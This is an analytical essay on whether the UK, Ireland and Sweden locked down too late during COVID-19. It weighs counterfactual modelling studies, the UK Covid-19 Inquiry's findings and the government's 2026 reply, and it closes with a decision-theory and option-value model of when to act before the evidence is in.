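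In the Irish study, Kamiya and colleagues estimated how hospital admissions over the following 50 days would have changed if each of three lockdowns in the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland had started at a different time. Starting earlier substantially reduced admissions in most cases. Starting the second lockdown a week earlier had no clear effect in either place, since the 95% range for the change included zero. People had already cut their contacts to about 60% of the normal level in October, before that lockdown began, and contacts tended to rise while it was in force. An earlier start would have replaced a week of falling contact with restrictions that people followed less closely than in the first or third lockdown.

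| Study | Place | What started earlier | By how much | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues | England | Advisory restrictions and lockdown | 1 week | 47% of deaths |
| Arnold and colleagues | England | Voluntary distancing and lockdown | 1 week | 74% of cases |
| Pei, Kandula and Shaman | United States | Control measures | 1 week | 54% of deaths |
| Palladino and colleagues | UK | Lockdown | Over 2 weeks | 90% of deaths |
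| Kamiya and colleagues | Ireland, second lockdown | Lockdown | 1 week | No clear effect on admissions |

During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American cities closed schools and banned gatherings at different stages of their epidemics. Hatchett and colleagues (2007) and Markel and colleagues (2007) compared these cities, and both teams linked early action to lower death rates. Kamiya and colleagues cite Markel's work as evidence that compulsory measures were crucial in preventing excess deaths.

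These comparisons use real outcomes rather than simulated ones, but the cities' policies were not randomly assigned. Cities that the virus reached later had more warning and may also have differed in wealth, crowding or earlier exposure to influenza. Influenza also spreads at a different speed from COVID-19. The 1918 studies therefore support the general case for acting early, but cannot show how much difference acting a week earlier would have made in March 2020.

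### Were infections already falling?

Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, argues that new infections in England were falling before the lockdown began. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) used daily hospital deaths and the range of times from infection to death to estimate when the people who died had caught the virus. By their estimate, these fatal infections peaked and R fell below 1 before the lockdown.

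REACT-2, a survey of a random sample of people in England, gave a similar result from separate data. It asked those with antibodies when their symptoms had started. Symptoms take 5.8 days to appear on average, so the answers imply that infections peaked before the lockdown, and slightly earlier than in the reconstruction from deaths. People may misremember dates or mistake another illness for COVID-19. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's very early figures look too high for this reason, but they calculate that such mistakes could not explain the whole decline in infections.

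The analysis also covered nine other countries. Infections began to fall at the time of a full lockdown in only two cases, Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. In the other cases, infections peaked before the lockdown or fell without one.

Knock and colleagues concluded the opposite, that only national lockdowns consistently brought R below 1. Their model used far more kinds of data, but Wood and colleagues argue that it could not have detected an earlier decline in infections. Its transmission rate could change direction only at 12 points, which the modellers placed at selected government interventions. Wood and Wit refitted the model with a more flexible curve and found that infections were falling before the lockdown. They also changed several of its assumptions about the course of the disease, so the flexible curve may not explain the whole difference between the results.

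Even if Wood is right that the lockdown did not start the fall in first-wave infections, acting earlier could still have prevented many deaths. The Knock rerun also moved the advisory restrictions earlier, so it removes the week before 16 March rather than the week before the lockdown. Infections were still growing fast for at least part of that week, since confirmed cases kept doubling every three days until around 22 March and lagged infections by roughly ten days. Wood's evidence is therefore a strong objection to the inquiry's description of the figure, but a weaker one to the estimate itself. Wood and colleagues also accept that lockdowns may have made infections fall faster. Sweden and Switzerland had broader waves, with several smaller peaks, when they did not lock down.

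### How much the answer depends on the model

Other researchers doubt that this kind of modelling can measure the effects of individual policies at all. Chin and colleagues (2021) describe such estimates in their paper's title as "non-robust and highly model-dependent". Wood and colleagues cite their paper among many criticisms of an influential study of European countries by Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London.

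The Flaxman team assumed that transmission changed only when government policy changed, and that each measure except the full lockdown had the same effect in every country. Sweden had no lockdown, so they treated its last intervention as if it were one. When Wood replaced the sudden steps in transmission with a smooth curve for England, infections fell before the lockdown in this model too. A third study, by Birrell and colleagues at Cambridge, held transmission constant until the lockdown, so infections in its model could not slow before then.

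Models with very different accounts of March 2020 can reproduce the same death curve, so a good fit to past deaths does not show which account is right. Forecasts are a harder test. Early in 2020, an Imperial College team predicted about 35,000 first-wave deaths in Sweden if the population kept its distance without a full lockdown, but Sweden had fewer than 6,000.

A forecast requires a guess about how people will behave, while a counterfactual model starts from estimates of what they did. The Swedish result shows how wrong the guess can be, but it does not test a model that reruns England's epidemic. The timing studies use quite different methods, from a large model of care homes and hospitals to a few straight lines fitted to case counts, and they agree that acting earlier in a fast-growing epidemic prevents deaths. Their agreement is weaker evidence of how many deaths it prevents, because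 the English studies all attribute most of the slowdown to government measures.

### What people did on their own

In both parts of Ireland, as in Spain, people changed their behaviour before the first lockdown. Kamiya and colleagues estimated that contacts had already fallen to about 60% of normal when it began on 28 March. They think milder restrictions and spontaneous caution were both likely causes. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) tried to separate these causes in the United States by comparing visits to businesses in neighbouring places under different rules. They concluded that people's own choices explained most of the fall in visits.

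English case data support the same conclusion. Arnold and colleagues found that growth in cases slowed between 20 and 23 March, three to six days after the date they used for voluntary distancing. Because about ten days pass between infection and hospital admission, much of the slowdown in infections probably began before 16 March, either because people with symptoms were isolating from 12 March or because others had become cautious. The end of community testing on 13 March may also have affected the case count.

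This matters because the reruns move the whole fall in contact forward by a week, including the part the government did not cause. If people were reacting to news from Italy or to rising British deaths, an earlier announcement would not have brought that news forward, and the models would exaggerate what the government could have achieved. But an official warning is also news, and people might have taken the virus more seriously on 9 March if the prime minister had asked them to stay at home that day. They might also have been less willing to comply when so few people had died. None of the models can show which effect would have been stronger.

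The estimate of 132,800 deaths for a lockdown a week later is even more doubtful, because it assumes an extra week of high contact while hospitals were filling up. Many people would probably have stayed at home by then whatever the law required, so the real total would have been lower.

### A larger second wave

Because an early lockdown leaves more people susceptible, some of the deaths it prevents in spring may happen in autumn instead. Knock and colleagues acknowledge this, and their estimates suggest that the effect could have been considerable. They estimate that R was 0.88 during England's second lockdown, in November 2020. Without immunity from the first wave, it would have been 1.05 and the epidemic would probably have kept growing. If the first wave had infected half as many people, R would have been about 0.97 by a rough calculation, so the second lockdown would have barely reduced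 infections.

Wood and colleagues see signs of such a trade-off in Portugal, Denmark and Switzerland, and in Eastern European countries that locked down early in the first wave. They argue that prolonging suppression into the summer of 2020 was probably not the best way to spread the load on hospitals.

Postponing an infection still had value in 2020. Knock and colleagues estimate that the share of infected people who died fell from 1.00% at the start of the first wave to 0.79% at its end, as hospitals became less crowded and treatment improved. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in December. Knock and colleagues suggest that a government could also have answered a larger second wave with earlier autumn measures, but Britain's record makes that hard to assume. The inquiry found it "inexcusable" that ministers repeated the spring's mistakes that autumn, according to the BBC's *UK did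 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. The inquiry did not claim that an earlier lockdown would have reduced the UK's death toll of 227,000 for the whole pandemic.

### What survives the objections

The case for earlier action in the first half of March 2020 holds despite all four objections, because it does not depend on the lockdown being what stopped infections from growing. Infections were multiplying several-fold in a fortnight, so anything that reduced contact sooner would have left fewer people infected when growth stopped. The two main estimates suggest that earlier action would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 10,000 to 34,000, although the true figure could be lower because of voluntary caution.

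The evidence for compulsion is much weaker. None of the English studies separates the effect of an earlier legal order from that of earlier advice, and Wood's reconstruction suggests that advice and voluntary caution may have been enough to stop infections growing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that earlier advisory restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Starting a measure sooner also helps little if it adds little to the changes people have already made, as with the second Irish lockdown.

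## Why governments waited for more evidence

On 16 March 2020 British ministers asked the public to stop non-essential contact, seven weeks after SAGE first estimated that cases were doubling every few days. Ministers waited partly because nobody knew how many people in the country had the virus. But by autumn 2020 the UK's four governments had much better data, and most of them still acted late.

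### Warnings in January and February

Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, wrote in an email in late January that there was "a very significant likelihood of this going global" and that it would be prudent to start planning. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that what he had seen by then suggested a pandemic was under way and possibly irreversible. SAGE's estimates of 28 January supported his view. According to Pym and Nathoo's BBC coverage, the inquiry's second report found that by the end of January ministers should have recognised a "serious and immediate threat" and begun urgent planning.

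Johnson did not chair a meeting of COBR, the British government's emergency response committee, until 2 March. Neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the February school holiday, according to the British Medical Association's magazine, The Doctor. The inquiry found that Johnson lacked urgency because he was optimistic that the virus would amount to nothing and was attending to other government business.

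The health secretary, Matt Hancock, helped sustain that optimism. He repeatedly assured the Cabinet that the UK was well prepared, and he told Downing Street that his department was managing the crisis effectively. The inquiry found these assurances unjustified, according to Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, published by barristers who represented bereaved families. Many others in government also believed that the country was ready.

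None of the four nations could expand testing and contact tracing quickly. Hallett notes that Public Health England, which investigated outbreaks in England, had a budget of £287 million for 2019/20, whereas the government later allocated £37 billion to its test and trace programme. The larger sum paid for far more than the agency had ever had to do, but the difference suggests how small the existing system was. Because laboratories tested few people, they found few cases, and the official count gave ministers little reason to question what Hancock told them.

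At the COBR meeting on 2 March, ministers still thought they had time to pass a new law. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already allowed the government to make emergency regulations at once, but officials advised against using it, partly because they doubted that a worst-case scenario would meet the act's test of urgency. They expected the peak in about eight weeks, which left enough time for a new bill. A briefing for Johnson also warned that using such extreme powers for the first time would "undoubtedly signal lack of grip". On the same day, SAGE's modelling subgroup said sustained transmission in the UK was likely.

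The government brought forward the introduction of its bill from 24 March to 19 March, and Parliament passed it in three sitting days. But the new act contained no specific power to order a lockdown, so ministers had to rely on a public health law from 1984. Hallett considers it remarkable that none of the four governments had anticipated or planned for a mandatory lockdown.

### Waiting for London

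Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services and could have moved earlier than England. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that their governments relied too much on the UK government to lead the response.

The Welsh case was partly an administrative muddle. SAGE's organisers invited the Welsh government's chief scientific adviser to the first meeting, but he did not go because health was outside his remit. His counterpart for health asked to see the results and first attended on 11 February, as an observer. The national agency, Public Health Wales, normally advised ministers only through the chief medical officer. Hallett found that the Welsh government did not consult the agency enough in January and February. Mark Drakeford, then first minister, told the inquiry he could not rule out that hearing the agency's views more directly would have changed what his government did.

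Northern Ireland depended on even fewer people for scientific advice. Its health department's chief scientific adviser was on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March, and nobody set up a group to interpret SAGE's advice for ministers there until he returned. The group began work on 27 April, more than a month after the lockdown started.

### How advisers and ministers waited for each other

SAGE's scientists did not always know what the UK government wanted to achieve or which measures it would refuse to consider. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who took part in SAGE's modelling subgroup, told the inquiry that he and his colleagues had spent too little time in early March modelling lockdowns in detail, because he had been unsure whether "such radical measures were politically acceptable". In Wales, a government scientist who asked about the strategy learned only that it was to reduce harm.

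Ministers told the public that they were "following the science". According to Hallett, a version of the phrase came up at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April. SAGE's remit covered only scientific matters, so it could not decide how much economic damage to accept to prevent a given number of deaths. Vallance later told the inquiry that the phrase had blurred the difference between advice and policy. Each side could therefore wait for the other. Scientists did little work on measures they thought politicians would reject, and politicians could point out that the scientists had not recommended them.

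Another reason for waiting was that Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to give up containment. He thought it best to continue until WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. According to Pym and Nathoo, the inquiry called this "the wrong approach" because the virus was already spreading so widely within the UK. WHO used the word "pandemic" on 11 March, and Britain abandoned containment the next day. But WHO's announcement was about the world as a whole and gave British officials no new information about their own epidemic. Six days earlier, SAGE had learned of intensive care patients who had caught the virus inside the country, which was far more relevant to whether containment was still working.

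Some people in government also worried about "behavioural fatigue", the idea that if restrictions began too soon, the public would tire of them and stop following them. Nobody was clearly accountable for this advice. SAGE had a subgroup of behavioural scientists, but the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had behavioural teams of their own, and Hallett found that the overlap sometimes led to a fragmented approach.

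People can tire of restrictions, as they seem to have done in Ireland's second lockdown. But officials who expected this fatigue had a reason to start early, because in a fast-growing epidemic an earlier lockdown can be much shorter, as Arnold and colleagues estimated for England.

SAGE gave ministers a single consensus view, a method it had adopted after a review of the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling subgroup, estimated that reaching consensus delayed advice by at most two days. Infections that double every three days grow by about 60% in two days, but Hallett still thought consensus was worth the delay because the advice drew on several disciplines.

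More seriously, the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally gave a level of confidence. Whitty and Vallance tried to convey the range of opinion when they briefed Johnson, but others who relied on the minutes could not see it. Woolhouse thought the emphasis on consensus gave ministers too few options. Another modeller, Leon Danon, said the subgroup's advice was less robust because teams from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated it. The mistaken doubling time gives their criticisms some support, since a team led from Manchester had argued for a figure of about three days.

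Scientists outside the advisory groups could not easily challenge the official figures. SAGE released a first batch of papers on 20 March but did not publish the minutes of all its meetings until 29 May. Vallance now thinks SAGE should have started publishing at the beginning.

Even when SAGE had the right figures, ministers could have trouble using them. On 22 July 2020 Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Hallett adds that Johnson was not the only minister who found scientific concepts difficult, and recommends basic training in modelling for decision-makers at the start of an emergency. One official's notes are weak evidence of how Johnson reached his decisions in March, but they suggest that ministers need more than a doubling time to understand how fast an epidemic is growing. The experiments on exponential growth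 bias found much the same with members of the public.

### Sweden's two standards of evidence

Sweden's government used different standards of evidence for different parts of its pandemic response, according to the final report of the Swedish Corona Commission (2022). In economic policy it put speed before precision. On 10 March 2020 the Public Health Agency, which led the country's disease control, raised its assessment of the risk of community transmission from moderate to very high. The next day the government and its allies in parliament announced an additional budget, and several more soon followed. The budgets paid for measures such as support for short-time work, delayed tax payments and higher unemployment benefits.

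The government accepted that it would make some mistakes. It allocated more than 300 billion kronor to pandemic measures in 2020 but spent only about half, and some of the support did not reach the people or businesses that needed it. The commission still considers the strategy correct and largely successful.

Swedish law requires measures against infectious diseases to be proportionate and based on science and proven experience, and officials cited this standard when they held back. Nobody had proven experience of a virus that was only a few months old, so officials who insisted on it had to wait for it or watch what happened in other countries.

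The commission argues that the government should have followed the precautionary principle here too and adjusted its measures later. It compares this to a fire service, which sends enough crews for a fairly large fire and stands some down if they are not needed. The comparison fits the economic measures better than the closure of businesses, because a finance ministry can keep money it has not spent, but a restaurant that closes for a month does not get its lost trade back. Doing too much was easier to reverse with the economic measures, which may be part of the reason why the government moved faster on the economy.

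Several of the steps that the commission thinks Sweden should have taken were fairly cheap, however. Many Swedes spent their winter holidays in northern Italy, where the virus was spreading by late February. From the end of that month, the commission says, officials should have:

- met people returning from winter holidays with clear information and told them to quarantine at home for at least seven days;
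- strongly urged anyone who developed symptoms to take a test, and told them where to get one;
- allowed health and care workers to take one test immediately and another five days later, so that they could return to work sooner.

By the middle of March, the government should also have temporarily banned entry to the country and closed indoor gathering places, including restaurants, shopping centres, hairdressers and swimming pools. It should have had the legal power to do so by then. Sweden did not lower its limit on public gatherings to 50 people until 29 March, which the commission calls remarkable. The commission agrees with the decision to keep schools open for younger children.

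The commission does not conclude that Sweden needed a long lockdown. Sweden's excess mortality over 2020 and 2021 was among the lowest in Europe, and many countries that locked down repeatedly did worse. But at times in spring 2020 its death rate was among the highest in Europe, and the virus reached many homes for older people. The government had expected to protect older people without slowing the epidemic as a whole, an expectation the commission describes as more of a hope than a plan.

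It also criticises the government for depending too heavily on the Public Health Agency, where the director-general alone was ultimately responsible for the assessments. Britain, which had a large committee that sought consensus, also acted late. Changing the number of expert advisers may therefore do little to make a government act sooner if it still waits for them to be confident.

Governments in many other countries also lost time in February 2020. In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its member states' request, reported that too many countries had chosen to wait and see rather than try to contain the virus. Like Hallett, the panel called February a lost month. It also thought the outbreak had probably met WHO's criteria for an international emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. Since so many governments made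 the same mistake, Johnson's optimism and Hancock's assurances cannot fully explain Britain's delay.

### How much of this is hindsight?

After an epidemic, an inquiry can easily find someone who predicted how it would turn out. Woolhouse was right in January 2020, but experts had also issued alarming warnings about swine flu in 2009, which turned out to be much milder than they feared. His email alone does not prove that ministers should have acted. It is fairer to judge each criticism against the information officials had when they made the decision.

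| Criticism | What officials knew then | What they learned later |
|---|---|---|
| The UK did not plan urgently in February | R of 2 to 3, cases doubling every three to four days, no vaccine | How deadly the virus was, how many people had no symptoms |
| The UK kept relying on containment until 12 March | Sustained transmission was likely, and some patients had caught the virus inside the country | How many people in the UK had the virus |
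| The UK did not lock down on 16 March | Hospitals would come under heavy pressure, and cases seemed to double every five to six days | The true doubling time was shorter |
| Sweden did not quarantine returning travellers | Northern Italy had a severe outbreak, and many Swedes were on holiday there | How many travellers had brought the virus home |

The strongest criticism of the governments is that they did too little in February. Planning for a lockdown or buying more tests would have cost little compared with the damage in the worst case they already knew about, and would have been sensible even if the virus had faded away. Sweden's failure to quarantine travellers is also hard to excuse, because its officials already rated the risk of imported cases as very high.

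The criticism that Britain should have locked down on 16 March depends heavily on hindsight. SAGE advised more distancing that day, and two days later it still could not tell whether advisory restrictions would be enough. A minister who believed that cases were doubling every five to six days could reasonably have hoped to learn more before ordering people to stay at home.

Hallett argues, without relying on later knowledge, that if the government had introduced the advisory restrictions sooner, it would have had time to find out whether they worked before deciding on a lockdown. Reliable data on a new measure took two to three weeks to arrive, so a government that wanted to try a mild measure first had to start it at least that long before the hospitals filled up.

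Dominic Cummings, who was Johnson's chief adviser in 2020, objects that the inquiry has rewritten history by playing down how wrong the scientists were. He says experts "advised us to do almost nothing" at first. Edmunds's testimony and SAGE's minutes from early March give his claim some support. But the inquiry found that government scientists had underestimated the spread of the virus, and it criticised Whitty by name, according to Pym and Nathoo. The opinion article in UnHerd makes the broader complaint that the inquiry's choice of witnesses made its conclusion predictable. That does little to weaken the finding on February, because SAGE's own minutes support it.

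The scientists' mistakes weaken the case against ministers for mid-March 2020. Those mistakes matter much less for the rest of the year, because by then the doubling time was no longer in dispute and governments had seen the results of responding late.

### Autumn 2020

Scientists had been predicting a second wave since early in the pandemic. By September 2020 the UK was testing far more people than in March and tracking infections much more closely, and all four of its governments knew that the virus was spreading more widely. A lack of information could no longer explain a delay, which is why Hallett called repeating the spring's mistakes inexcusable.

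In England the government had lifted most restrictions on 4 July, despite advice that this was high-risk. In August it subsidised restaurant meals through a scheme that ministers had designed without scientific advice. As infections rose in September, it considered but rejected a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown with a fixed end date. It limited social gatherings to six people and later introduced local tiers with different rules. Hallett judged that neither measure was likely to work. England entered a second national lockdown on 5 November, about six weeks after she thinks a circuit breaker should have begun.

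The Treasury, which was responsible for economic advice, had opposed the circuit breaker. In a September paper for the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, it described the likely economic effects as "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly". According to Hallett, the paper contained no analysis of what would happen to the economy without a circuit breaker. The Treasury's chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, told the inquiry that it could not model this reliably because too little was known about the virus and how people would respond to it. But if economists could not estimate the economic damage from waiting, they had no sound basis for concluding that it would be less than the damage from acting.

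Johnson also sought out scientists who disagreed with his advisers. On 20 September he met several of them, including Carl Heneghan and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. It is not clear how much they influenced him. Hallett wants SAGE to hear from a wider range of experts. That might have helped it correct its estimate of the doubling time sooner in March, but in September more disagreement could also have given a reluctant prime minister reasons to wait.

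When Johnson decided on a lockdown at the end of October, the government justified it partly with draft worst-case scenarios. These describe what could happen without countermeasures, so they will not come true if the countermeasures work, but ministers and journalists often treated them as forecasts. When fewer people died than in the scenarios, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for exaggerating. Governments that act early will often face this problem, because a successful measure prevents the harm that would have shown it was necessary.

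The Welsh government was more willing to use a short lockdown, but it was slow to start one. Its advisers called for further restrictions on 5 October, and the two-week "firebreak" began on 23 October. If infections had been doubling every two weeks, they would have grown almost 2.5-fold in those 18 days. Hallett found that the firebreak came too late to reduce R significantly. From August to December, Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations. She thinks this was probably because local restrictions failed and measures were lifted too quickly.

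Johnson often bypassed his Cabinet, while Drakeford's Cabinet was fully involved and usually decided by consensus. The inquiry prefers the Welsh approach, but that approach did not prevent an 18-day delay.

In Northern Ireland, ministers from rival parties argued over what to do. Advisers recommended six weeks of restrictions, but the ministers agreed on four, beginning on 16 October. They extended the restrictions for a week, let them lapse for a week and then brought them back for two weeks. The week's gap was associated with a 25% rise in cases, although other causes may have contributed.

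Scotland's government acted faster, imposing strict local measures as soon as outbreaks appeared. Cases grew more slowly there than in the other nations, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. This is the inquiry's best evidence that a quick response can make a harsher one unnecessary, but it comes from a single country. Scotland had also lifted its first lockdown more gradually than England, and it differs in population density and how much people travel. Wales also tried local restrictions, without success, so what the measures were and how quickly they began probably mattered more than whether they were local.

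A circuit breaker "might conceivably" have spared England its November lockdown, according to Hallett, but this is not certain. Ireland's second lockdown is a reason for caution, because it would not clearly have worked better if it had started earlier. There is a stronger case against how the English government made its decision. It had good data and a specific proposal, which it rejected without estimating what would happen if it did nothing.

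Sweden also responded slowly. In July its government asked the Public Health Agency for three scenarios covering a whole year, but it did not request regular updates until late November. On 8 October the government was told that the situation could become worse than the agency's worst case. The Swedish Corona Commission says it should have immediately added measures beyond the household quarantine the agency had recommended. The government only started work in August on a law that would let it close businesses, and the law came into force in January 2021, after the virus had been spreading widely for two months.

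### Alpha and Delta

The Alpha variant, which spread more easily than earlier forms of the virus, emerged in Kent in autumn 2020. Hallett considers the appearance of such a variant entirely foreseeable. Variants in general were foreseeable, but nobody could have known when one would appear or how fast it would spread. Scientists needed several weeks of data to be sure that Alpha was spreading faster, and it kept spreading while they collected the data.

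The governments can still be faulted for what they did as cases rose. All four kept to their plans to relax restrictions over Christmas, and changed course only when infections had reached critical levels. In January 2021 they locked down again and closed schools. They could have postponed the relaxation without knowing exactly how transmissible Alpha was, because cases were already growing rapidly.

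The governments responded differently to the next variant, Delta, which emerged in March 2021. They postponed the planned easing of restrictions so that more people could get vaccinated first. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry says they had learned from the earlier lockdowns.

Experience probably helped, but the choice was also easier. In March and September 2020, ministers had to order people to stop doing things they were free to do. In 2021 they only had to extend existing rules. They also knew what they would gain by waiting, because vaccination protected more people every week. The response to Delta therefore shows that the governments could act cautiously when that meant keeping restrictions in place. It is much weaker evidence that they had learned to impose new restrictions quickly.

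### The inquiry's lesson and the government's reply

Hallett's lessons for a future pandemic include "the absolute requirement for quick and decisive action". She argues that when a virus spreads exponentially, governments that act quickly with milder measures have a better chance of avoiding a lockdown, which she thinks they should avoid if at all possible. She also wants them to plan for several scenarios and set clear objectives, so that advisers know which options to examine.

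Her 19 formal recommendations are mostly about how governments take advice and make decisions, including who attends SAGE, which committees run an emergency, when officials publish advice and how parliaments supervise emergency powers. None sets an infection level or growth rate at which ministers should act.

The UK Government (2026) replied on 25 March 2026, acknowledging in its foreword "a failure to respond quickly enough" in the pandemic. It broadly agreed with the recommendations and said it had already carried out some. It will invite the chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to SAGE from the start of an emergency. In new guidance, it proposes one Cabinet committee for strategy and another for operations, with a central taskforce to support them if the emergency lasts. Officials have also written a plan for how government would operate in a pandemic, and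 tested parts of the new system in a national exercise in autumn 2025.

These changes deal with some of the causes of delay in early 2020. Wales would not have to ask for a seat at SAGE, and ministers would not have to invent a committee structure during a crisis. The government is less firm on publishing scientific advice. Hallett wanted officials to publish it routinely and at the earliest opportunity, with limited exceptions, but the government's guidance is to release SAGE's papers "as and when appropriate". So outside scientists might again have to wait to check a figure such as the doubling time.

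The government's reply concentrates on the inquiry's formal recommendations, and the government has passed the other findings to its policy teams. The main improvements it lists concern structures, guidance and communication, and none commits ministers to act at a particular point. In autumn 2020 ministers had data, advice and committees but still put off the decision. A future government could do the same under the new arrangements.

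## When it is rational to act before the evidence is in

Hallett wants governments to act quickly, but she does not specify in her recommendations how strong the evidence should be before they act. A government that closed its schools for every worrying outbreak would do a lot of needless harm, since most outbreaks never become pandemics. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s. In their models, the right time to act depends on how the harm from a false alarm compares with the harm from delay, and on how much a government can learn by waiting.

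### A model of acting or waiting

Suppose a new threat is severe with probability p and otherwise harmless. The government can introduce a temporary measure that costs C. If the threat is severe and the government acts at once, a loss of L remains. If it waits for one period, it learns whether the threat is severe, but a severe threat then causes a loss of kL, where k is greater than 1. If the threat doubles twice during the wait, k is 4.

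A government that acts now always pays C and also suffers L if the threat is severe, so its expected cost is C + pL. A government that waits pays nothing if the threat is harmless and C + kL if it is severe, so its expected cost is p(C + kL). Acting now is better when C + pL is less than pC + pkL, which simplifies to:

(1 − p)C < p(k − 1)L

The left side is the expected cost of a false alarm, and the right side is the expected extra damage from waiting. The cost of the measure in a real emergency cancels out, because the government pays it whether it acts now or later.

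With p = 0.1 and k = 4, the condition is 0.9C < 0.3L, so acting now is better if L is more than 3C, even though the threat is probably harmless. The table shows how large L/C must be for other values of p and k. The last column corresponds to a two-week wait with a three-day doubling time.

| Probability that the threat is severe | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 33 | 4.1 |
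| 10% | 9 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

Early action can be justified against a threat that is unlikely to be severe if the threat moves fast enough. A threat with a 1% chance of being severe and a k of 25 justifies early action under nearly the same conditions as one with a 10% chance and a k of 4.

If the government can lift the measure as soon as the threat proves harmless, a false alarm costs less than C. Suppose a lockdown lasts 12 weeks in a real epidemic but only two in a false alarm, and its cost is proportional to its length. A false alarm then costs C/6, and L has to exceed only half of C. Acting late can also raise the cost of the measure itself. Arnold and colleagues estimate that England's lockdown lasted about twice as long as it would have if it had started one week earlier. If acting late doubles the measure's cost, the threshold falls from 3C to about 2.7C. The change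 is small because the extra cost arises only if the threat is real.

### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that one period of waiting settles the question. If the government learns nothing by waiting, it will face the same odds and a larger threat later, so it should either act now or not at all. It should act if C < p(M − L), where M is the loss without any measure. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development makes the same point about environmental policy in *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, which says that delay gains nothing if people cannot resolve their ignorance by waiting.

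Waiting may also fail to settle the question. If there is an even chance that it will, and the government would act anyway if the answer stayed unclear, the expected saving from waiting halves and L has to exceed only 1.5C. SAGE was in a worse position on 18 March 2020, because it expected hospitals to come under heavy pressure before it could tell whether the new measures were working.

Early action can hide the evidence that a government needs. If a country locks down and sees few cases, the lockdown may have worked or the virus may never have been much of a threat, and officials will not know whether they can safely lift the lockdown. If this leads them to keep an unnecessary measure three times as long, a false alarm costs 3C, and L has to exceed 9C. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that the early theory left this problem out and dealt with "independent learning",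 in which information arrives with time whatever anyone decides.

Governments can partly avoid the problem by collecting evidence that does not depend on letting the harm grow. A survey of antibodies in a random sample of people shows how many have had the virus, and dividing deaths by that number gives a fatality rate even during a lockdown. Some measures, such as mass testing, both slow an epidemic and produce information.

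If threats keep coming and one in ten is severe, a government that always acts will respond to nine false alarms for each real emergency. The inequality already includes the direct cost of these false alarms. At the threshold of L = 3C with k = 4, acting early in the one real emergency prevents extra damage of 9C, which equals the cost of the nine false alarms.

The 3C threshold does not include any loss of trust. If each false alarm made people less willing to cooperate next time, and this did as much harm as the measure itself, L would have to exceed 6C. If each false alarm instead reduced compliance by 5%, compliance would be at 63% of its original level when a real emergency came after nine false alarms.

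These figures are only illustrative, and the pandemic provides little evidence of how large the effect is. The Swedish Corona Commission notes that people in several countries protested, sometimes violently, when governments imposed new lockdowns. But those governments were responding to real waves of infection, so the protests show that people resented repeated restrictions, not that they had stopped believing warnings. A government also loses trust when it fails to warn people about a real threat.

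Finally, the measure may be hard to undo. If a false alarm leaves a country with a permanent rule whose total cost is 10C, L has to exceed 30C. Some pandemic measures outlasted the reasons for them, so a government should not count a measure as temporary just because it plans to lift it.

### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced this version of the idea in 1974 for decisions that destroy part of the natural environment. The OECD gives the example of a planner who can either keep a forest or permanently clear it for farming, and who will learn how valuable the forest is only in the next period. Keeping the forest for good brings a total benefit of 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it brings 140 in either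 case.

Suppose both outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest today would bring 200. Keeping it for good is worth 190 on average, so a planner who compares only these two choices will clear it. But a planner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable, which is worth 320, or clear it if it does not, which is worth 140. Waiting is worth 230 on average, so the planner should wait.

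The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. Pindyck had argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that firms cannot recover most of what they invest but can often delay investing until they know more. For example, a factory might cost 1,600 and make one item a year forever. The item sells for 200 now, and from next year its price will be either 300 or 100, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings an expected profit of 600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it has an even chance of making a profit of 1,700. That chance is worth about 773 today, which is more than the expected profit from building now.

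Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compared the two theories and concluded that they were formally equivalent. In both, option value has the form

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where A and B are the payoffs from two choices and E is the average over what might happen. The expression cannot be negative, because someone who has learned the outcome can still make the choice they would have made without knowing it. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something by waiting.

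The OECD cites later work by Christian Traeger showing that the two concepts are related but distinct. In the forest example, learning is worth 40 to a planner who has already decided not to clear the forest today, because it raises the average benefit from 190 to 230. Being able to postpone the decision is worth only 30, because clearing the forest at once would have yielded 200.

Option value supports whichever choice keeps more possibilities open, though people often use it as an argument for waiting. The OECD discusses global warming, where money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, which is a reason to wait, but the damage from warming may also be irreversible, which is a reason to act.

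The same conflict appears in the act-or-wait model. Waiting saves an expected (1 − p)C because the measure may prove unnecessary, but it adds an expected p(k − 1)L in damage. In a pandemic, a government can lift a lockdown after two weeks, although it cannot restore the lost schooling and trade. It cannot reverse deaths, and each additional infection causes more infections. Option value therefore favours early action when the government can really lift the measure later, and waiting when the measure would be permanent.

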